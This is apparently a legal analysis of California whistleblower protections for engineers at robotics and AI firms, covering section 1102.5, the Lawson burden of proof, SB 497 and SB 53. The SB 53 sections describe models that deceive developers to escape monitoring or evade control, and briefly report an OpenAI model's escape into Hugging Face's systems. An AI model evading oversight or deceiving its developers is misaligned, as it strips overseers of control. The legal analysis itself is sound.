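Technical standards for robots are mostly voluntary. The best known is ISO 10218, a safety standard for industrial robots that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. An American company does not break the law just by departing from it, unless a regulation makes it binding. The standard can still support a report, because OSHA may treat an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised, and the employer's general duty covers recognised hazards.

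A hospital case gives some encouragement to employees who report breaches of technical standards. Gerardo Segura sued Santa Clara County, alleging that it fired him for reporting that a public hospital had not followed standards for sterilising equipment. A federal judge let part of his suit continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *California County to Face Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* (2026). But hospitals face much closer regulation than robot makers, so the case may be less helpful to robotics employees.

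The established standards also fit humanoid robots poorly. A conventional industrial arm stands on a fixed base, and cutting its power usually makes it safer, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person next to it. In 2025, ISO was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. ISO 13482, an older standard for personal care robots, is closer to household use but is also voluntary. Figure could therefore argue that no law required the certified emergency stop Gruendel wanted.

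Suppose an engineer warns that the same robot is too strong to sell to families. Workplace rules do not help her, and the federal duty to report dangerous defects in consumer products generally applies only once a product is on the market. A company that sells a defective robot may have to compensate people the robot injures. But California's product-liability law comes largely from court decisions, and section 1102.5 refers to statutes, rules and regulations. New York's whistleblower statute expressly includes judicial decisions in its definition of law.

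In California, comparing the test results with what the company tells buyers would help the engineer. If the company advertises the robot as safe around children although its own tests suggest that a blow could fracture an adult's skull, she could reasonably suspect a breach of consumer-protection law. Without such a false claim, her case would probably be weak in California, though in New York she could rely on the danger itself.

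### A model that gives out weapons information

Kim's warning about bombs and biological weapons is harder to connect to a violation. His lawyers cite a federal statute that makes it a crime to tell someone how to make such weapons while knowing that the person intends to use the information for a violent federal crime. The complaint refers to users whose violent intentions xAI "knew or had reason to know" about, but the statute requires actual knowledge, and a company with millions of users will rarely know what any one of them intends.

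Kim can answer that he is an engineer and that a reasonable mistake about the law is enough. He can also cite *Kolla's*, in which Justice Liu described a disclosure as a report of a violation or "potential violation". That helps if a court accepts that releasing Grok could have led xAI to break the weapons law. He still needs some reason to think xAI might have had the knowledge the crime requires. His position would be much stronger if he had reported that Grok gave bomb instructions to a user who had announced an attack, and that xAI had seen the exchange and done nothing.

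On bias, the complaint cites a provision of California's Government Code that says nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. Because "should" expresses an aim, xAI can argue that a chatbot's biased answer does not violate the provision. The provision may be more useful for Kim's public-policy claim, which requires a statute that states an important policy but does not require him to show that xAI broke it. A court could still find the wording too general to limit an employer's right to dismiss people.

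Kim's lawyers also argue that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate. This may be the easiest theory to connect to a binding law, because consumer statutes forbid false descriptions of a product. Kim would have to show what xAI told the public and why his findings gave him reason to think it was false.

### Breaking European rules

Section 1102.5 refers to local, state and federal law, not European Union (EU) law. Suppose an engineer in Palo Alto reports that her manager has misdescribed a model to avoid testing required by the EU, as Kim alleges Ba did. If the company broke only EU law, subdivision (b) probably does not protect her. Subdivision (c) has the same limit, so she may also lack protection if she refuses to help with the deception.

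She could argue that she reasonably thought the whistleblower statute covered violations of European law. This would probably fail, because her mistake would be about what the statute covers. A reasonable mistake helps her only if it leads her to believe that the company has broken an American law.

Her best option is to find an American law that the same conduct may have broken. If the company also told American customers or investors that the model had passed the European tests, she could report suspected consumer or securities fraud. She would have a weaker basis for a report if the company made the false statement only to a European regulator. New York's definition of law doesn't include EU rules either, but an employee there could still report a substantial danger that the missing tests might have revealed.

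### A research dispute as a report of fraud

*Chatterjee v. Google* shows how a disagreement about AI research can become a whistleblower case. In April 2020, Google researchers posted a paper claiming that their AI could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours and match or beat the results of human experts. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, was responsible for assessing whether the method had commercial uses.

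His account comes from an amended complaint, Bohm Law Group's *Chatterjee v. Google, Inc* (2023). He alleges that his team's own experiments gave mixed results. He says the researchers adapted Google's method to each chip but left competing tools on their default settings. One of those tools failed to finish more than a third of its runs, and the researchers counted each failure as a win for Google.

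An unfair comparison in a scientific paper is not usually illegal, so Chatterjee's case depends on who might have relied on the paper. Google was discussing a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with a chip-design software company, and he feared the paper would mislead that company into signing. He also believed that exaggerated results could affect the share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and that the flawed experiments broke promises Google had made to shareholders in its published AI Principles and code of conduct.

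The first of these theories looks strongest, because a company that knowingly misleads a customer to win a contract may be committing fraud. Chatterjee says internal emails show the researchers withholding information from this customer. It is less plausible that one technical paper noticeably moved Alphabet's share price, and promises of "scientific excellence" are vague.

Chatterjee alleges that he told Google the claims were fraudulent and that he would take the matter to the chief executive and the board. Google fired him in March 2022. It said publicly that it had dismissed him with cause and that it stood by the version of the research published in *Nature*.

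In July 2023, a California judge issued a tentative ruling that declined to dismiss his whistleblower and wrongful-termination claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). At that stage the judge did not have to decide whether the paper was misleading or why Google fired him. But the ruling suggests that AI researchers can use section 1102.5 in a dispute about test results if they can explain who might be defrauded.

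Gruendel's warning about misleading investors was similar. This approach works only when a company has made claims that its own tests contradict. If it has made no claims about safety, an employee may have no false statement to report, however dangerous the product is.

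## Proving retaliation, and what a successful claim brings

Even if the law protects an engineer's report, she has to connect it to her dismissal. The employer knows why it fired her and holds most of the evidence, so the outcome often depends on how much each side has to prove.

### Who has to prove what

Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code already contains the two-step test that Ganz and Koch recommend. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. If she does, the employer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for "legitimate, independent reasons" even without the report. Lawyers call this the same-decision defence. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, explains "clear and convincing"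 as "highly probable" in a draft jury instruction.

*CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024), the Council's model jury instruction, defines a contributing factor as anything that tends to affect the outcome of a decision, alone or with other factors. The employee's report doesn't have to be the main reason for the decision. The employee's motive for reporting doesn't matter either, so an engineer who reports a faulty brake partly because she dislikes her manager has the same protection as one who acts from conscience.

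The employer's action must also be serious enough to affect the terms or conditions of the employee's job. Dismissal qualifies, but a slight that only upsets her does not. Gruendel's allegation that his safety meetings with Adcock went from weekly to quarterly would probably not support a claim by itself, but it may help show that Adcock was losing patience with him. Taking away an AI researcher's access to computing power is a closer case, because she may be unable to do her work without it.

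### The paint salesman who changed the test

The legislature added section 1102.6 in 2003, but many courts kept using an older test that the US Supreme Court created for discrimination cases in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Under that test, the employee makes a basic case, the employer gives a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext.

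In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected the older test for section 1102.5 claims. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint products in Lowe's home improvement stores. He alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to PPG's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually stopped the practice, but the supervisor continued to evaluate Lawson and later recommended firing him.

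PPG had a plausible reason for firing Lawson. He often missed his sales targets, his evaluations had fallen sharply, and he had failed to meet the goals of a performance improvement plan. The federal trial judge applied the older test, found too little evidence that this reason was a pretext, and ended the whistleblower claim without a trial.

Justice Kruger explained that the older test is meant to find one true reason for the employer's action, whereas section 1102.6 allows for several. An employer may be honestly dissatisfied with an employee's work and also want to punish him for a report. Under the older test, that employee could lose because the dissatisfaction was genuine. Section 1102.6 requires him to prove only that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

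PPG objected that judges would have to send too many weak cases to trial. Justice Kruger replied that an employer can still ask for judgment before trial if it has strong enough evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway, and that complaints about the low threshold should go to the legislature. The ruling did not decide Lawson's case, which the federal appeals court sent back to the trial judge to apply the correct test, according to the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

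The decision matters to Gruendel because Figure says it fired him for poor performance, and he doesn't have to prove that it invented this reason. A jury could accept that Figure was unhappy with his work and still find for him, unless Figure shows that it would very probably have dismissed him anyway.

### When the employer would have done it anyway

According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), an employer using the same-decision defence must prove that it would have acted "anyway at that time". Showing that it had a legitimate reason, or that it might have dismissed an engineer eventually, is not enough.

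Some employers meet this burden of proof. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a county employee lost her job after complaining that the county had given her work below her grade. The county said she had been insubordinate, disrespectful and dishonest. She had admitted in an email that she had been "difficult" to work with and "unwilling to cooperate", according to the legal writer Joanne Deschenaux. The appeal court found the county's undisputed evidence strong enough to decide the case without a trial.

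An employee can also prove retaliation and recover no damages. In *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), a sheriff's deputy named Lampkin had stopped a man in a parked car. The man turned out to be a retired deputy and, by Lampkin's account, hinted at his connections in the department. Lampkin reported the encounter. He alleged that the man's friends then had Lampkin suspended and his home searched. The jury found that his report had contributed to the department's actions but that the department would have taken them anyway, and it awarded him no damages.

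The trial judge nevertheless ordered the county to pay Lampkin $400,000 in legal fees and about $52,000 in costs. The appeal court cancelled both awards in July 2025, nearly eight years after he sued, because a plaintiff who obtains no relief has not brought a "successful action". An earlier appeal decision, *Ververka*, held that the defence also rules out a court declaration that the employer broke the law.

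California's discrimination law is more generous on this point, because an employee who proves discrimination may still recover legal fees or obtain an injunction even if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway. Whistleblowers can prove their case more easily, but they get no remedy if this defence succeeds. This is harsh, because an employee usually cannot know before suing what other reasons the employer had. The argument for a complete defence is that, without one, a passing remark about someone's complaint could make an employer liable for a dismissal it had good reason to carry out.

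### The 90-day presumption

Timing is often an employee's best evidence, and a law called SB 497 has given it more weight since January 2024. If the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected conduct, the court presumes retaliation until the employer offers evidence of another reason.

The text of the act, the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), puts this presumption only into section 98.6, which protects people who exercise their rights under the Labor Code, and section 1197.5, which concerns equal pay. The act changed the penalty in section 1102.5 but added no presumption there. The Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces these laws, reads it the same way in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. However, the National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It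 Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) includes section 1102.5 among the sections where the presumption applies.

Most whistleblowers can avoid this gap because section 98.6 also covers whistleblowing. It refers to the chapter that contains section 1102.5 (Chapter 5 of Part 3 of Division 2 of the Labor Code). An engineer who reports a suspected violation can therefore sue under both sections and use the presumption for her section 98.6 claim. Gruendel and Kim have sued under both sections, and each says he raised concerns within 90 days of losing his job.

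The route may not work for every report under SB 53. According to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, the legislature put that law's employee protections into a new Chapter 5.1, which section 98.6 does not mention. An AI researcher who reports a catastrophic danger but no violation of law may not get the presumption.

An employer can rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a legitimate reason. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), an analysis of the bill, gives the example of a worker caught stealing the day after she exercised her rights. The presumption applies, but the employer can easily overcome it. According to the committee, the employee must then show that the employer's reason is a pretext. *Lawson* removed that burden from section 1102.5 claims but did not decide how to prove a claim under section 98.6. An employee therefore has good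 reason to use both sections, because the presumption spares her from proving a link at the start of the section 98.6 claim, and section 1102.5 makes the employer meet a much higher standard at the end.

The senator who proposed the bill pointed out that the Labor Commissioner's office had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation complaints, and blamed the dismissals largely on the burden of proof. The figure does not show how many of those complaints had merit. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents answered that courts already consider timing, and that 90 days can be too long to suggest retaliation, especially if the employee received a raise or promotion in between.

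Figure could try the same argument, because it gave Gruendel a raise five weeks before it fired him. But according to DDG, he alleges that his most detailed written warnings came only a few days before the dismissal. If so, the raise shows little about how Figure reacted to them.

### An invented case, with two endings

Suppose a safety engineer named Ruth works for a Californian company that makes warehouse robots. In March, she receives a rating of "exceeds expectations" in her annual review. On 4 May, she emails the head of engineering that someone has disabled the switch that cuts a robot's power when the gate to its enclosure opens. Technicians are now working within reach of a live machine. She attaches records of two near misses and writes that she thinks disabling the switch breaks workplace-safety rules. On 12 May, the company dismisses her, citing poor performance.

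Ruth can easily show that the law protects her email. She sent it to someone with authority over her, and the records give her reasonable cause to suspect a violation even if she has misread the rules. She must then show that the email contributed to her dismissal. The eight days and the March review support her case, and her lawyers find a message from 5 May in which the head of engineering asked the personnel department how soon the company could let her go.

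The company replies that Ruth missed two deadlines in April. The jurors may believe this and still conclude that the email contributed to the decision. The company must then convince them that it would very probably have dismissed her on 12 May even if she had never sent the email. Ruth wins because nobody had complained to her about the deadlines before 4 May, and two colleagues who missed the same deadlines kept their jobs.

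Suppose the review, the email and the eight days are the same, but an audit in April found that Ruth had signed off four brake tests she never ran. The company had dismissed two other engineers for the same thing the year before. On 1 May, three days before her email, the personnel department wrote her dismissal letter and dated it 12 May. Even if the head of engineering was glad to see her go, and the jury decides that the email played some part, the company has strong evidence that it would have dismissed her on the same day for the false test records. If the jury agrees, she recovers nothing, however serious the danger she reported.

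Her claim could succeed if the dates were slightly different. If the company had planned to dismiss her on 30 June and moved the date up to 12 May after reading her email, it would struggle to show that it would have fired her on 12 May anyway.

### What a successful employee can recover

Section 98.6 entitles an employee to her job back, along with lost wages and benefits. An employee can also sue for damages under section 1102.5. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection*, a model jury verdict form, has spaces for past and future earnings and for mental suffering.

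If Ruth earned $180,000 a year and spent eight months looking for work, she lost $120,000 in pay. If her new job pays $20,000 a year less, she can also claim for some of the difference in future years. She may also seek the value of company shares. Technology companies often give employees shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years, and an employee who leaves early usually loses the shares that have not vested. Shares worth $300,000 that were due to vest in August would add more to her claim than the lost pay. The company could argue that she might have left before August or that nobody can reliably value shares in a private company.

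Gruendel and Kim also ask for punitive damages, which a jury may award to punish especially bad conduct. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. When the employer is a company, a senior person must also have taken part in the conduct or approved it. This may be easier to prove in a start-up, where a founder often makes such decisions personally.

Since 2021, a judge has also been able to order the employer to pay a successful employee's legal fees. According to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, this change made many good claims worth bringing. Without it, a claim for a few months' pay could cost more to pursue than it would bring in.

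Reinstatement after years of litigation is of limited use to an engineer who has found another job, and neither side may want it. An early injunction could be worth more. According to the law firm Goodwin (2017), a 2017 law, SB 306, lets the employee or the Labor Commissioner ask a court to reinstate the employee while the investigation continues. They need to show only reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law. Goodwin warned that companies might have to work for many months with someone who was accusing them of retaliation. But reinstatement benefits the people a dangerous product might hurt, because a safety engineer who stays at work can keep checking the product.

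Some employees of AI developers can seek similar injunctions under SB 53. According to the text published by FindLaw, the judge must consider whether the alleged retaliation would frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The company may still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct.

### Why the penalty is a weak deterrent

The Labor Code also provides a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation of section 1102.5 or section 98.6. Before SB 497 took effect in 2024, the penalty for violating section 1102.5 applied only to corporations and limited liability companies, and the money went to the state. The penalty now applies to every employer, and the money goes to the employee. In setting the amount under section 1102.5, the Labor Commissioner considers the harm to the employee and the effect on her colleagues' willingness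 to use their rights.

A $10,000 penalty is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. LawAI concludes that a penalty this small will not deter a large AI developer, but that an employee's own lawsuit might.

Ruth's lost pay and shares would come to $420,000, 42 times the maximum penalty for one violation. A senior AI researcher may have millions of dollars in unvested shares. These shares can also give the company a reason to dismiss someone, as Kim alleges, because the company keeps them if nobody sues. Damages for the lost shares take away that gain.

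The company may worry more about the evidence Ruth's lawyers could obtain than about the money it might have to pay. They can demand test results, incident records and messages between executives. Some of these may become public at trial, and a worker later injured by the robot could use them to show that the company knew about the danger. Judges can keep trade secrets out of the public record, but a company will find it harder to justify hiding every record of a near miss. A confidential settlement can keep most of this material private.

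These costs are uncertain and usually come years later. Lampkin waited more than five years for a verdict. An executive who expects a safety delay to cost the company tens of millions of dollars this year may risk a lawsuit, especially if most dismissed employees never sue.

### How long an employee has to act

In California, an employee generally has one year from the retaliation to complain to the Labor Commissioner, according to the state's Department of Industrial Relations. Before 2021, the deadline was six months. An employee can sue without first going to the Commissioner.

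California's general time limits allow longer for most lawsuits, usually three years for damages under section 1102.5 and two years for a public-policy claim. A claim for the civil penalty may have to come within one year, so it is safest to treat one year as the deadline for everything. Gruendel sued less than three months after his dismissal and Kim after about nine.

Waiting to file can weaken a case even if the employee meets the deadline, because colleagues change jobs and companies delete old messages. An injunction that keeps an engineer at work is also most useful in the first weeks.

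### Arbitration behind closed doors

Many employment contracts require the employee to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. If she sues anyway, the company can ask the judge to enforce that requirement. Her complaint normally stays on the public record, but the arbitration hearing, the evidence and the decision are usually private. She also loses her right to a jury, and she can rarely appeal.

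California tried to stop companies from requiring workers to sign arbitration agreements as a condition of employment. Section 432.6 of the Labor Code forbids employers from requiring workers to give up the right to take Labor Code claims to court. But the Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and according to the Department of Industrial Relations, an injunction prevents the Labor Commissioner from applying section 432.6 to agreements covered by the federal act.

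An employee can still challenge an agreement that is seriously unfair. In *Velarde v. Monroe Operations* (2025), an appeal court refused to enforce one that the employer had buried among 31 documents. According to Proskauer's *California Employment Law Notes*, the employee had to sign them quickly, while a personnel manager waited, before she could start work that day. This argument would be much harder to make for an AI researcher who had a week to review her contract with a lawyer.

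Arbitration can be quicker than a trial, and an engineer who is looking for work may prefer to keep the dispute private. An arbitrator can also award her the same damages as a court. But that privacy does more harm to other people than to the employee. If Ruth's case goes to arbitration, she may recover every dollar she is owed, but the technicians who work near the robot and the warehouses thinking of buying it may never see the records of the near misses.

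Because the Labor Commissioner is not a party to an employee's arbitration agreement, she can still investigate the retaliation and sue the employer, as she did for the bartender in *Kolla's*. An engineer who has signed such an agreement therefore has another reason to complain to her within the one-year deadline.

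## California's 2025 law on frontier AI (SB 53)

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, gives little protection to an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, fills part of that gap for some employees of the companies that train the largest AI models. It also places new legal duties on those companies. Any employee can report a breach of those duties under section 1102.5, so the duties may help more people than SB 53's own whistleblower protection does.

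California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the duties in the Business and Professions Code and the whistleblower rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.

### Which companies the Act covers

The Act applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can exceed the threshold by improving a model it already has. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

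Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, and outsiders disagree about which of them qualify. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also says that no existing model comes near the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that count. LawAI counted only companies publicly known to have crossed the threshold. On 26 January 2026 it found two, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI counted as large.

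The list is probably longer now. Anthropic told the legislature that the bill would govern companies like itself, and both Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models. xAI has probably become a large developer, because SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and an affiliate's revenue counts. The Act defines an affiliate by control, so a minority stake should not make an investor an affiliate, although Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* suggests that the revenue of major investors might count too.

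The Act protects an employee's reasonable belief about what her information shows, but her employer must actually be a frontier developer. She may not be protected if she reasonably but mistakenly believes that it is one.

### Which employees it covers

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

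- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers), causing death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

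A researcher who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons is clearly a covered employee. LawAI thinks the definition could also include anyone who works on information security, since those employees protect the weights. The wording supports this reading fairly well, because the Act's general definitions count stolen weights as an incident only if someone dies or is hurt, while the whistleblower chapter adds loss of property. On a narrow reading, the definition might include only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether it covers an engineer who trains models but leaves the safety tests to colleagues.

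The Act's notice rule may help some employees show that they are covered. A frontier developer must either display a notice of these rights in its workplaces or send one to every covered employee each year and have her acknowledge it. A company that sends individual notices has to decide who should get one. If it later denied that an employee was covered, her signed acknowledgement would be good evidence against it. An employee whose company only displays the notice would not have this evidence.

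### What a covered employee may report

A covered employee can report information that she has reasonable cause to believe shows either a catastrophic risk that puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger" or a breach of the Act's duties. She may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

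A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
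- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. San Francisco Public Press, in a comparison with laws for other industries, misreads the Act in listing it as giving no protection before harm occurs. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but the list of incidents mainly determines which employees the Act covers.

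### New violations that any employee may report

In April 2025, before SB 53 passed, LawAI pointed out that a Californian law protecting employees of AI companies who report violations would probably be redundant, because section 1102.5 already protected them. SB 53 avoids this redundancy partly by protecting reports of danger. It also creates new violations, and section 1107.1 expressly preserves the right of other employees to report them under section 1102.5.

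| Duty | Who must comply | A breach an employee could report |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large frontier developers | The company skips a test its framework promised |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The report leaves out the results of an assessment |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers | The company claims a safeguard it has switched off |
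| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | All frontier developers | Managers agree to keep an incident quiet |
| Send that office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Large frontier developers | The summary omits an alarming assessment |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

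Suppose a designer in the marketing department of an AI company prepares a web page saying that outside experts tested the latest model for biological risks. She then sees an email showing that the company cancelled the tests. She is not a covered employee, but she can report the false statement under section 1102.5 because SB 53 prohibits such statements. Even if the company successfully defended the statement as an honest and reasonable mistake, she would keep her protection as long as she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

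The ban on false statements may also help with the problem of European rules, because it is not limited to statements made to Americans or to the public. If a manager in Palo Alto misleads a European regulator about the catastrophic risks of a frontier model, an engineer there can argue that the company has broken California law. The ban would not help her if the false statement concerned only bias or copyright.

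The framework duty's usefulness depends largely on the companies, because they write their own frameworks. A company can easily break a promise never to release a model that fails a named test, but a promise to "consider" further safeguards gives an employee almost nothing to report. Companies therefore have a reason to be vague. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

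Large developers can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The National Law Review explains that only the Attorney General can sue to collect these fines, although employees can sue over retaliation. Smaller frontier developers do not face the fines, but section 1102.5 still protects their employees when they report a breach, because it covers suspected violations of law whether or not they carry a fine.

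### The anonymous channel and an honest hunch

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously within the company. Every month, it must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and any action taken. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, which should make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. A report that accuses an officer or director is not shared with that person.

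LawAI warns, however, that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the Act does not expressly forbid them to try.

SB 53 sets two standards of belief. An employee may use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief.

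Suppose a safety researcher named Lena finds three odd answers about viruses in a model's logs and honestly fears that the model could help someone make a weapon. She runs no tests and does not ask the biologist at the next desk, who would have told her the answers were nonsense. She reports her fear through the anonymous channel, but her manager recognises her writing style and fires her. Lena used the channel properly, but if a court finds her fear unreasonable, she has no retaliation claim under the Act. Section 1102.5 would not help her either, because it also requires reasonable cause.

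An employee dismissed for using a reporting channel the legislature created might argue that the dismissal violates public policy. She could also argue that a company that tries to identify the author of a report has not provided an anonymous process. A court might accept either argument, but she could hardly count on that when deciding whether to report.

There is a case for two standards, because a company can check a weak internal report at little cost, while a lawsuit based on a hunch is expensive for everyone. But the two standards work well together only if the reporter stays anonymous. The legislature could have closed the gap by forbidding retaliation against anyone who uses the internal channel in good faith.

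### What she can ask a court for

The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5. An employee can ask the court for an order that protects her while the case continues, and the court can award her legal fees if she wins.

The Act does not explicitly provide for back pay or compensatory and punitive damages. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Tech Policy Press), Luskin (2025) expects this omission to cause more litigation. An employee who reports a breach of the Act can avoid the problem by also suing under section 1102.5, because the Act's remedies add to those in other laws. The omission is more serious for an employee who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, because she cannot use section 1102.5. Luskin mentions California's public-policy claim as an alternative, and SB 53 may now supply the policy that such a claim needs.

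### A robot that could kill one person

Most robot makers fall outside the Act because they have never trained a model of the required size. Even if a frontier developer built a humanoid robot and a covered employee found that it could punch hard enough to kill someone, one death would be far below the Act's threshold. An accidental blow also would not be murder or assault, since those crimes require some kind of intent.

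She would have a better argument if a faulty software update could make hundreds of robots escape their users' control at once, but she would have to persuade a court that many separate injuries formed a single incident.

The employee has a stronger basis for reporting once somebody is hurt. If one of the company's frontier models controls the robot, a loss of control that injures even one person is a critical safety incident, and the company must report it to the state. Any employee who learns that managers have concealed the injury can report a violation. Before the first injury, when her warning would do the most good, she has to rely on workplace-safety law or point to a false statement by the company.

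### A model that helps plan a weapon

A model that gives a user expert help in making a nerve agent fits the definition much better. The covered employee who reports it does not have to show that anyone has made the weapon or that the company knew what the user intended. Having to show such knowledge is a serious obstacle under the federal weapons statute that Kim's lawyers cite.

She does need some reason to think the model's help goes beyond what the user could find elsewhere. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making one. A test in which people without training got further with the model than with a search engine would be good evidence.

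The Act's list of weapons leaves out ordinary explosives, so advice on building a large bomb would not qualify, however many people it might kill. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI notes that this excludes attacks directed by a human, whatever their scale.

### A model out of control and 49 expected deaths

The Act's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. LawAI uses the figure of 49 deaths to criticise it. Suppose a covered employee reports that a model is evading its developer's control and that she expects 49 people to die. Those deaths alone would not meet the threshold, but a disaster that kills 49 people will usually injure others, and two serious injuries would bring the total to 51.

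How she arrived at 49 also matters. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of 490 deaths and a 90% chance of none, the expected number is 0.10 × 490 = 49, but there is a material risk of far more than 50 deaths, so the Act should protect her report. If she is confident that the incident could not kill or seriously injure more than 49 people, the risk does not qualify unless the property damage could exceed $1 billion. She would be wise to describe the plausible worst case as well as the average.

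If the harm is too small, she may still be able to report a breach. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages the risk of models evading its oversight. If a model does this and the company ignores its own procedure, she can report the breach, and so can colleagues who are not covered employees.

A developer may have no duty to report a model's escape if it injures nobody. For example, the escape in which an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems would probably not count as a critical safety incident unless the model had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

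### Would Gruendel or Kim have qualified?

Gruendel would not have qualified even if the Act had been in force when Figure fired him. Figure is not known to have trained a model near the threshold. Its investors include Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, but investment from a large technology company does not make a robot maker a frontier developer. A fractured skull also falls far short of the Act's definition of a catastrophe.

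Kim would have had a much better case under SB 53. LawAI counts xAI as a frontier developer, and Kim joined its safety team full-time in July 2025. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, say he helped collect data there on catastrophic risks such as bioweapons. That would very probably make him a covered employee from then on. xAI could dispute whether he was covered earlier, while he led research tools.

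Whether SB 53 protects Kim's warnings also depends on their subject. Kim alleges that he tried to warn Ba that Grok might help someone develop anthrax, and that Ba was not concerned. This warning could qualify if Kim had reason to think Grok could give expert-level help, but the complaint describes no test results on this point. His warnings about ordinary bombs and his findings on racial bias would not qualify.

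Kim's written report in August and his briefing of Musk three days before Ba fired him were about the bias project. Under SB 53, he would have to show that his earlier warnings about biological weapons contributed to the dismissal. He would still need section 1102.5 for the later reports.

Ba's alleged misrepresentation of Grok Code 1 might have broken the Act if it concerned catastrophic risk and the model was large enough. But Kim does not say he reported it.

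### How the bill became narrower

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts to write what became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on the report's recommendations.

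Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, weeks before the governor signed the bill, restricted the protection to employees in safety roles. To meet objections, legislators also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

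It is unclear who asked for the whistleblower changes. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details. His staff acknowledged talks with the trade group TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

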